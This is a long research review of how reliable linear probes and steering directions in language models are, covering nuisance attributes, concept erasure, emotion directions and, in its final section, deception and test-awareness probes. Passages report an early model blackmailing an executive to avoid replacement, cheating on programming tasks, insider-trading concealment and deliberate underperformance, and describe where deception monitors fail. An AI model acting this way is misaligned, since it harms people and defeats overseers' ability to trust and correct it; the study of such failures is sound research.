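The probes read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at seven layers. For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes by three methods, including logistic regression and the difference of means. Klein also controlled how often the concept and the nuisance attribute went together in the training examples. At a setting of 0.9, 90% of reviews that praise the service also praise the food, and 90% of those that criticise the service also criticise the food. At 0.5, the two opinions are unrelated.

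The main measure is the average change in the score when only the nuisance attribute changes, as a fraction of the gap between the two classes:

$$\text{nuisance sensitivity} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\big(s(x_i') - s(x_i)\big)}{\Delta_T}$$

Here $s(x_i)$ is the score of an original text and $s(x_i')$ is the score of its edited version. The sign $d_i$ is $+1$ if the edit moves the nuisance attribute towards the value that accompanied the concept in training, and $-1$ if the edit moves it away from that value. The gap $\Delta_T$ is the difference between the average scores of texts with and without the concept. A sensitivity of 0 means no net shift, and a sensitivity of 1 means a net shift equal to $\Delta_T$.

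Klein computes $\Delta_T$ on test texts in which the two attributes are unrelated. In the example above, the gap is then 1 and the sensitivity of $T + 0.6N$ is correctly 0.6. If the texts had the 0.9 correlation instead, the food would widen the gap to $1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 1.48$, and the sensitivity of the same score would appear to be only 0.41.

### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivities

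The table shows the range of sensitivities, at a training correlation of 0.9, among ordinary probes that were statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one. A probe was equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its area under the curve and the best probe's lay within 0.01 of zero.

| Concept | Nuisance attribute | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
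| Surgeon or nurse | gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative opinion | first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only the remark about the food moved the "service" score of Qwen's most sensitive service probe 83% of the way to the other class. In three of the four settings, the most sensitive probe was between two and a half and almost five times as sensitive as the least sensitive one in at least one model. The ratio was similar for negation, but even the most sensitive negation probe hardly responded.

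Accuracy did not predict which probes were sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from $-0.61$ to $+0.38$ across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to its own concept did not identify the sensitive probes either. When workers rewrote the remark about the service, all the most accurate service probes moved by 84% to 119% of the gap, regardless of their sensitivity to food.

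### Why probes pick up the nuisance attribute

The two settings with product reviews give the clearest evidence that the training examples are responsible. Negations are naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). But when Klein imposed the same 0.9 correlation on both attributes, the median sensitivity was higher for first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06), the opposite of what we would expect if probes relied on whatever normally occurs with the concept. With balanced examples, the net shift was within 0.08 of zero for the best probes in the biographies and in both product settings.

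*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for service can also use the food, even when the service alone separates the examples perfectly. Suppose a layer has one activation for service and one for food. Two reviews that praise the service lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two that criticise it lie at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. A classifier that uses only the service activation gets all four right, and the nearest reviews are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The direction $(1, 1)$, which gives the food equal weight, puts every review at a distance of 1.41. A classifier trained to maximise the distance to the nearest review will therefore use the food, because it agrees with the service in the two reviews closest to the first boundary.

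Balanced examples did not fully solve the problem for restaurants, where the best Qwen probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. The network itself is partly responsible. If praising the service changes the activations by $u$ and praising the food changes them by $v$, both of length one and with cosine similarity $c$, the difference of means is $u + kv$, where $k$ is 0 for balanced examples and 0.8 for a correlation of 0.9. Its sensitivity to food is

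$$\frac{(u + kv)\cdot v}{(u + kv)\cdot u} = \frac{c + k}{1 + kc}$$

With balanced examples, this is $c$. In the restaurant setting, the service and food directions had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, which makes sense because both involve praise. This overlap roughly predicted the sensitivity of the balanced difference of means, with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression was much less affected by the overlap, because it can tilt away from the food direction. The difference of means may therefore be better for showing how a concept changes the activations, as Pahde and colleagues argued, but worse for measuring the concept in a text.

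### Balancing, erasing and choosing

The main drawback of balanced examples is that enough reviews that praise the service and criticise the food are hard to find. The best Qwen service probe also had a lower area under the curve with balanced examples (0.924) than with correlated ones (0.966), but this does not show that balancing makes a probe less accurate. Klein tested each probe on texts with the same correlation as its training examples, so the food helped to predict the service in the correlated case.

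If such reviews are scarce, an analyst can erase the nuisance attribute from the activations before fitting the probe. Klein computed the average difference in activations between reviews of good and bad food, once among reviews that praise the service and once among those that criticise it, and removed both differences. For occupation in Qwen, erasure lowered the sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 with almost no loss of accuracy. For service, the sensitivity to food fell from 0.83 to 0.34, so erasure does not always remove the nuisance attribute's influence completely.

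Computing the difference separately within each class is important. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used method that erases the overall difference instead, which includes some of the concept when the examples are correlated. Suppose one activation equals $T$ and another equals $N$. With the 0.9 correlation, reviews that praise the food differ from the others by $(0.8, 1)$ on average. Removing this direction leaves only a multiple of $T - 0.8N$. The average of $T - 0.8N$ is 0.1 whether the food is good or bad, so a linear classifier can no longer detect the food across all reviews. But among reviews with the same opinion of the service, $T - 0.8N$ is 0.8 lower when the food is good. It is 0.2 for a review that praises everything and 0 for one that criticises everything, so the two are hard to tell apart. Erasing within each class removes $(0, 1)$ and leaves $T$ intact.

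He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When a concept and an attribute are associated, no erasure can hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal of the concept. They tested overall and within-class erasure on chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the concept and the chest tube used to treat it as the attribute. Overall erasure reduced a linear probe's area under the curve for collapsed lung by 0.176, and within-class erasure reduced it by 0.042. A nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube within each class about equally well after either method.

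The advantage depends on a strong association. The planned test of whether erasure within classes did less damage was not significant after correction for multiple tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them weakly associated. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) modifies overall erasure to preserve the covariance between the activations and the concept. He and colleagues' proof implies that this version must leave some of the attribute within the classes. On the X-rays, it performed almost the same as *LEACE* after the linear probes were retrained.

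An analyst can also choose among existing probes. Klein selected the probe that best ranked the concept on texts where the concept and the nuisance attribute conflict, such as reviews with good service and bad food. This requires nuisance labels but no edits. The table lists the resulting sensitivities for Qwen before the slash and for Gemma after it.

| Concept and nuisance attribute | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen on conflicting texts | Same, with erased probes included |
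|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Opinion, negation | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Opinion, first person | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

The average loss in area under the curve was at most 0.012 for ordinary probes, and at most 0.007 with erased probes included. The rule works because real scores are noisy, so any influence from the food opinion puts some conflicting reviews in the wrong order. It would not detect the fault in $T + 0.6N$, which ranks the conflicting reviews perfectly. A score that was the opposite of the food opinion would also pass.

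The area under the curve fell more in an additional test on online comments, where the concept was toxicity and the nuisance attribute was a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. With correlated training examples, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Choosing probes by their performance on conflicting texts, with erased probes among the candidates, cut Qwen's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 but lowered the area under the curve by 0.034. Klein reports this test separately because the judges rejected most of the edits; replacing one group with another often changes what a comment claims.

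### How far to trust the edits

The judges are language models, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote most of the edits. Klein checked the judges on restaurant reviews with human labels. Of the edits that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, compared with 83% of all edits, but the judges rejected half of the correct ones. Klein also planted errors in accepted edits. Both judges accepted at most 8% of the reversed opinions and at most 18% of the changes in the strength of an opinion.

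The negation edits are the weakest. Two other language models read a sample of accepted ones and judged 12% and 22% of them wrong. One problem is that replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion harsher. The ranking of the probes by sensitivity hardly depended on which edits Klein included, but the size of the food effect did. For the most accurate Qwen service probes, the effect was 0.46 to 0.89 on accepted edits and 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits.

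Each setting also tests only one named nuisance attribute, so a service probe that doesn't respond to the food could still respond to the length of the review or the price of the meal. The edits show which changes to the text affect a score, but they don't show what the network uses.

### Steering one concept without moving others

Researchers often study what a direction does inside a network by steering, which changes the activations along that direction while the model runs. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering one concept also changes others. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given sentence.

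By the usual correlational measures, the features looked well separated, and most predicted only one concept. Steering gave a different picture. For each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", the researchers strengthened the feature that correlated best with it and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target}|}{\sum |\text{changes in values of the other concepts}|}$$

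The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. These figures look worse than they are because the denominator adds up many changes. For sentiment, it covers eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average unwanted change was half as large as the wanted one, which is still a lot. The researchers also set each feature to five times its highest value in training, and a lower value might have changed the other concepts less.

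Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. This helps predict their combined effect but does not make either feature selective. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 2. Steering both raises each concept by 3, but each feature still changes both concepts. Mueller and colleagues measured these changes with probes on the final layer, so a "tense" probe that also responds to sentiment could make steering look less selective than it is. They did check that the probes were accurate for their own concepts and near chance for the others.

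A steering direction can also be unselective because of how it was built. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, made one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule behind it, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each direction was the difference between a model's activations under an instruction to apply the framework and its activations under a neutral instruction. Prompting for one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. Steering with either direction moved both scores in much the same way, and at the lower steering strength, between a fifth and more than half of the paired answers were word-for-word identical.

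The two directions can be written as $s + d$ and $s - d$, where $s$ is the part they share and $d$ is the part that distinguishes them. Only 5% to 8% of the squared length came from $d$. The rest resembled the direction for an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one. Nicolson and colleagues had the same problem with regular and irregular blood vessels, whose directions became similar when they shared counterexamples. Contrasting the two frameworks with each other removes $s$, but steering with that contrast at its natural strength had only about a tenth of the effect of prompting.

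The method can produce selective directions, since the directions for optimistic and pessimistic tone did separate at twice their natural strength. The main test used only eight moral dilemmas, though the central comparison gave the same result on 24 more. A language model scored the answers, and a second model agreed only weakly with its Kantian scores.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes reporting the effect on the target value minus the effect on other values. If judges see more emphasis on the target in 70% of steered answers and more emphasis on other values in 62%, the net effect is 8 percentage points. Studies that steer a single concept usually report only the target effect, which is 70% in this example.

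### When a model agrees with human coders

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, and they usually check the labels against those of human coders. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement shows reliability but not validity, because a model can reach the right label using something that is only correlated with the concept. If food and service are both good or both bad in 90% of the restaurant reviews, a model that uses only the remarks about food will agree with accurate service labels 90% of the time. With equal numbers of good and bad reviews, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

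People can make the same mistake as the model. Pita cites a study in which a language model and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both treated negations as signs of rejection, although in these conversations negations weakly predicted attraction.

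Agreement figures can also be hard to interpret when a label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts with fewer than 14% positive labels. Human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was below 0.45.

Validity checks beyond agreement are uncommon. *The Proxy Presumption* examines 17 influential papers that propose text measures of social concepts and finds that none fully ruled out nuisance attributes. It also examines a score for gratitude in online comments. The score was accurate and fairly stable across variations in method, but the comments' topics, estimated from their vocabulary, accounted for 78% of its variation. A vocabulary measure of topic will also pick up words such as "thanks", which are evidence of gratitude itself, so a researcher has to decide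 which words belong to the concept before treating such an overlap as a fault.

Pita proposes breaking a concept into yes-or-no questions taken from its theory. For the moral concept of care, a model would answer separately whether the text mentions suffering, whether someone's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a stance on it. The model would quote the words that support each answer, and a stated rule would combine the answers into a label. Researchers could then see which question caused an error. Pita has not yet tested the method on data, and a model could take a shortcut on each question just as it could on the whole concept. Edits like Klein's would test for this. If a model changes its label for the service when only the food remark has changed, its agreement with the coders depended at least partly on the food remark.

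## Emotion directions in language models

Asokan and colleagues had to look for excited people in existing recordings, but researchers who work with text can have a language model write as many stories about excited people as they need. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) starts from 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". The researchers asked the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for short stories in which a character feels each emotion. They ran the stories through the same model, recorded its activations, and used them to compute one direction per emotion.

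Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes the recipe in more detail. Claude wrote 12 stories for every pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and situation. The direction for emotion $e$ is

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)\left(\bar{a}_e - \bar{a}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

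where $\bar{a}_e$ is the average of the activations over the stories for that emotion, and $\bar{a}_{\text{others}}$ the average over the stories for all the other emotions. The columns of $U$ are the main directions along which activations vary in neutral dialogues, and multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes them. What remains is a difference of means, with some of the variation in general style taken out.

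The labels in this concept set are assumed because they come from the request, and each is correct only if the model wrote what was asked. An independent replication gave the same prompt to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and discarded 493 of the 1,300 texts it produced, almost all because they named an emotion, which the prompt forbids. Claude probably follows this rule better, but a story can follow it and still fail to convey the requested emotion. A character meant to be brooding may seem merely sad, and readers would need to check for this.

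The choice of counterexamples also affects the direction, as it did with the blood vessels in the melanoma test. The "afraid" direction includes the unpleasantness that fear shares with sadness and guilt if the counterexamples are neutral texts, but not if they are stories about sadness and guilt.

Barenholtz discusses an example of this from *The Pain Axis*, in which Tagliabue and colleagues fitted directions for pain in 25 open models. When the counterexamples included fearful and other negative sentences, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. When the researchers built the directions using neutral sentences as counterexamples, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. The low similarities were the original evidence that the models represent pain in particular rather than distress in general.

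### Emotion or vocabulary

The ban on naming the emotion is meant to make the directions follow the emotion rather than the word. Barenholtz tested whether it can do that using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words it tends to occur with. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, so word order was ignored and no network processed the story.

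Anthropic had not released its stories, so Barenholtz used those from the replication, which cover 12 emotions. Directions made from the averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories on topics left out of the fit, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Directions made from the vector of the emotion word alone identified it for 28% to 33%. The ban evidently leaves much of an emotion's vocabulary in place. Anthropic's sample story for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and words for these events often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text.

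This shows that such stories can be sorted correctly using little more than vocabulary, though not that Claude's directions follow vocabulary. The same objection applies to Anthropic's first check, in which researchers ran the directions over a large collection of documents and found that each one responded most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion. Passages about fear also contain words associated with fear, so the fear direction could be responding mainly to those words.

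Their second check is much better. The researchers took a prompt in which a user says they have taken Tylenol and asks for advice, and changed only the size of the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the activations just before the model's reply moved further along the "afraid" direction and less far along the "calm" direction. The wording hardly changes, as in Klein's edits, and Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors cannot test such cases.

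The name "fear" may be wrong, because changing the dose changes the danger, and the user may not be frightened. A direction for danger, or for replies that tell someone to call an ambulance, would give the same result. To separate these from fear, an analyst would need texts in which fear and danger don't occur together, such as one about a climber who is calm on a fraying rope or a man who panics at a rubber spider.

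### What steering changed

Anthropic also steered the model. In one experiment, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. The model was more likely to choose an option when they added the direction for a pleasant emotion while it read that option.

In another, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, while the released version rarely does. Steering towards "desperate" raised the early version's rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The two directions had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly.

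Steering is stronger evidence than sorting stories because it shows that the directions affect what the model does. It also suggests that they represent more than general distress. Despair and nervousness are both unpleasant and tense, yet the blackmail rate rose when the researchers added "desperate" and when they reduced "nervous". Moderate steering towards "angry" also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

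Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation for some steering effects in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. Steering along an arousal axis made models refuse more or fewer requests, and they propose that it does this by changing the scores of particular words. In Llama 3.1-8B, 77.1% of refusals contained "I can't" at the start, and the activations that favour such words lie on the unpleasant, low-arousal side. When they froze the scores of 21 typical refusal and compliance words after the first position, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect.

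These words clearly matter for refusal, but they may not explain the whole effect of steering. With the words frozen, steering towards low arousal still raised refusals from 26.0% to 44.0%. Either steering also works in other ways, or the frozen scores already contained its effect. Anthropic's results are also hard to explain by emotional vocabulary alone, because steering towards "desperate" sometimes led to cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

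### Representing an emotion and having one

Anthropic says that none of this shows whether language models feel anything. A network needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, so researchers should expect to find one whether or not the network can feel fear. Steering shows that this representation affects behaviour, but the representation would also have to affect behaviour if its only function were to write convincing characters.

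The directions are also unlikely to represent a lasting mood. Anthropic found that they mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions and may return to tracking the assistant's at the end. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" direction first rose while the model read desperate emails from other people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and treats these findings as evidence about emotion concepts rather than complete emotions.

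### Ratings from the model itself

If the directions carry emotional meaning, they should be arranged roughly as psychologists arrange emotions, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Testing this requires valence and arousal ratings for every emotion, which Sun and colleagues got by prompting the model.

The researchers took their examples from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people have labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, so at least the emotion labels are measured. To get a direction for each emotion, they subtracted the average activations for neutral comments from the average for comments with that emotion. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word from -1 to 1 for valence and for arousal, and averaged its answers to three prompts. They used regression to find the axis along which the 27 directions best matched the valence ratings, and did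 the same for arousal. In Llama, the correlation with the ratings was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

An axis that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, without ordering the emotions within each group, could reach the valence correlation of 0.97. Llama rated 13 of the emotions between 0.50 and 0.90 and the other 14 between -0.80 and -0.30, so a yes-or-no label for "pleasant" would correlate 0.98 with its ratings.

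The arousal ratings are lopsided in another way, with only sadness (-0.60) and disappointment (-0.47) below zero. These two emotions account for about 58% of the variation in the list, so an axis that only separated them from the rest would match the ratings fairly well.

The regression also chose the axes to match the same ratings that the researchers compared them with, so some agreement is guaranteed. If it could combine ten components freely, it would match 27 random numbers with a correlation of about 0.6. The method penalises large weights, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues ran a fairer test by applying the finished axes to 44,728 English words that people had rated. At the best layers, the correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the arousal axis accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. The researchers explain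 that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. That is probably part of the reason, but people also rated the words without context.

### Why the source of the ratings matters

When the ratings come from the model, the comparison tests whether the model's answers agree with its activations, but not whether either agrees with people. Llama rated surprise as somewhat unpleasant, at -0.30, so an axis that put surprise among the unpleasant emotions would count as correct even if most people enjoy surprises. The agreement is still informative, because the ratings could have been unrelated to how the model processes emotional text.

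Sun and colleagues repeated the fit with human ratings of the emotion words. The correlation for valence stayed at 0.97, while for arousal it rose to 0.95 in Llama and also rose in two other models. So the result doesn't depend on using a model's own ratings. The two ways of choosing the arousal axis gave somewhat different axes, though. Their cosine similarity was above 0.65 at every layer, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees, while for valence it was above 0.90.

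Human ratings do not correct the examples, because people rate the word "anger" for arousal without reading the angry comments, some of which will be weary rather than furious. Each comment gets the arousal rating of its category, just as Asokan and colleagues took each clip to show a lively face because of its emotion label.

### A map compared with human ratings

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used human ratings from the start but did not fit an axis to each one. They trained a classifier to tell apart each pair of emotions in GoEmotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them, so emotions that are easy to separate lie far apart. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions for every layer. They then rotated and scaled each map to fit the valence and arousal ratings in ANEW, an older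 set of word ratings, and checked whether it fitted better than maps with the emotion names shuffled.

The agreement was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, and 34 of the 80 layers of the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Chance alone would give about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in the large one. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their results are not independent, but the overall result is still unlikely to be due to chance.

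Passing the shuffling test is weak evidence that a map captures arousal, because the test scores both dimensions together. Suppose four emotions have human ratings of $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, with valence first. A map with no arousal puts the first two at $(2,0)$ and the last two at $(-2,0)$. The squared ratings add up to 20, and arousal contributes only 4 of that, so the map accounts for 80% of the variation. With a few more emotions in each corner, such a map would easily pass the test.

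The choice of comments may also have made the maps tidier. Choi and Weber first had each model name the emotion in each comment and kept only the comments it labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. This removes doubtful examples but favours comments whose emotion is easy for that model to identify.

Their maps are V-shaped, with neutral at the point and the pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. Arousal in such a map is close to the strength of feeling, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so an axis for strength of feeling could be mistaken for an axis for arousal. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they steered the generation of text. Steering along the arousal axis raised the text's arousal rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, by up to 0.50. Steering towards pleasant emotions raised it by 0.49, and steering towards unpleasant ones by 0.22.

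### The same model with different stories

Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated Anthropic's analysis in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. They found the line along which the emotion directions differ most (the first principal component) and the perpendicular line along which they differ next most (the second). They compared positions on the first line with human ratings of valence and positions on the second with human ratings of arousal, without using regression to fit the lines to the ratings.

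For valence, the correlation at the best layer was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, both open models, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Gemma's correlation peaks early and drops sharply in the middle layers, while Apertus's stays near zero until halfway through the model. An analyst who looked only at the same relative depth in both open models might wrongly conclude that one of them has no valence axis.

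The table compares the results for arousal. Those for the two open models are the highest over all layers.

| Study | Model | Examples | Ratings | How the axis was chosen | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | model's own | fitted to the ratings | 0.87 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | human | fitted to the ratings | 0.95 |
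| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude's stories | human | second component | 0.66 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Apertus's stories | human | second component | 0.17 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Gemma's stories | human | second component | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus's stories | human | second component | 0.21 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma's stories | human | second component | 0.41 |

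In the last four rows, changing which model writes the stories matters far more than changing which model reads them. Apertus's results for arousal correlate better with human judgments when it reads Gemma's stories than when it reads its own. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma writes more about racing hearts and other signs of agitation, but they did not check the stories for this. If they are right, the low correlations are due to the stories rather than the models.

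A low correlation between arousal and the second component means only that arousal isn't the second-largest difference between the emotions in those stories. The model may still represent arousal. Sun and colleagues had to combine several components to recover arousal in Llama, where no single component correlated with it above 0.54. The replication didn't include steering, so it doesn't show whether the two models use what it found.

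### Faces and stories

Vision-language models take both pictures and text, so researchers can look for the same emotion in each. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in three such models for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The examples come from seven sources: three sets of generated stories, two collections of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), artificial portraits, and artificial scenes meant to evoke an emotion.

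The first component generally correlated strongly and stably with human valence ratings. The second component's correlation with human arousal ratings varied more from source to source, with strong and weak cases among both the texts and the pictures. But each correlation is based on only six emotions. The correlations are reported as absolute values because the sign of a component is arbitrary, and two unrelated lists of six numbers have an absolute correlation of about 0.38 on average. Some of the variation in the arousal correlations may therefore be noise.

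The comparison of whole arrangements is more convincing. On a scale where 1 means the six emotions have the same arrangement, the median similarity was 0.99 for different models given the same source and 0.90 for the same model given different sources. On a second measure, the medians were 0.95 and 0.66. Even the two collections of real faces produced different arrangements. With RAF-DB, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger, while most other sources put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. As with the "dog" and "sofa" photographs in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, two collections with the same labels define somewhat different concepts.

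Within one model, the text and picture directions for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, yet they worked almost equally well for steering. Adding a picture-based direction to Qwen3-VL while it processed new faces raised the probability of the matching emotion about 140-fold on average (measured on a logarithmic scale). On RAF-DB, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the faces but the predicted gender for only 2%.

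Two directions can have low similarity and still have similar effects. The text and picture directions for anger may share one part and differ in the rest, like the two "bed" directions from ADE20k and Pascal. Both would then have the same effect on an output that depends only on the shared part.

### Is there one arousal concept?

The evidence for valence is fairly good. Something close to pleasantness is the largest difference between emotions in Claude, in the open models and in most of the picture sources, regardless of who wrote the stories. Xing and colleagues' steering results also support shared concepts of particular emotions, since a direction for anger made from stories changes how a model interprets a face. Averaged directions from their three models also worked in a fourth, Gemma-3, after the researchers translated them into its activations.

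These results don't establish that the models have a single concept of arousal. The steering across texts and faces used the six emotions, and anger can transfer between the two without a shared arousal axis. The high correlations come from an axis that researchers fitted to the ratings it was meant to match, and that axis did poorly on single words. When researchers did not fit the axis to ratings, the result depended on the examples they used. The models may still have one arousal concept that most of these examples capture poorly.

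In a better test, people would rate the arousal of each story and each face, rather than of the emotion word. An analyst could then compare agitated with subdued stories within each emotion, as with the facial markers, and fit an arousal direction to the difference. If that direction also ranked the faces as the raters did, within each emotion and in several models, there would be good reason to speak of one arousal concept. A failure would be harder to interpret, because faces may not show arousal reliably.

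## Deception and awareness of being tested: labels taken from the prompt

In the emotion studies, researchers labelled a story fearful because they had asked for a fearful story. Researchers who build deception detectors often do the same, labelling an example deceptive if the prompt told the model to deceive. Other probes are meant to detect when a model recognises a test, because test results would be misleading if the model behaved well only in tests. Examples for these probes are usually labelled as tests if they look like tests or include a statement that the model is being tested.

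### A true statement labelled deceptive

Many later studies start from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe is trained. The researchers insert a factual statement as the model's answer, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The prompt before it is either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". A logistic regression learns to tell from the activations which prompt preceded the statement. It isn't given the activations for the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answer, so it can't use the way the statement ends.

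According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the inserted statements are true, so the examples labelled deceptive contain no lies. The labels may still be acceptable, because the probe is meant to detect the intention to deceive rather than the lie itself. But they then assume that a model has this intention while it repeats a true statement, such as a fact about whales. The probe could separate the same examples by detecting the instruction in the prompt.

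Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied", when the two instructions are equally common:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% when told to deceive, the agreement is 0.8. For inserted true statements, both rates are zero and the agreement is 0.5, so the instruction is no better than chance as a label for lying. At an agreement of 1, the training examples cannot distinguish a probe that detects lies from one that detects instructions.

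### How the probes did on new cases

The original probe nevertheless did well outside its training data. Natarajan and colleagues report areas under the curve above 0.96 for cases such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) points out that in cases like the insider trading, the model deceived without being told to. The probe must therefore respond to more than the word "deceptive".

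The same method worked less well when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B. The average area over ten sets of test cases was 0.689, and the area for deliberate underperformance was 0.518. The lowest, 0.374, came from cases in which a model under pressure may contradict facts it knows. An area below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one of these cases, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who was allowed to leave out or play down information, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

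To find out what affected performance most, they trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent rather than particular content. The result is consistent with that, but a probe that detected only the instruction would also depend far more on the prompt than on the facts. Jayabahu ran a control in which the inserted answers didn't state the value the model had been asked for, so there was nothing to lie about, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

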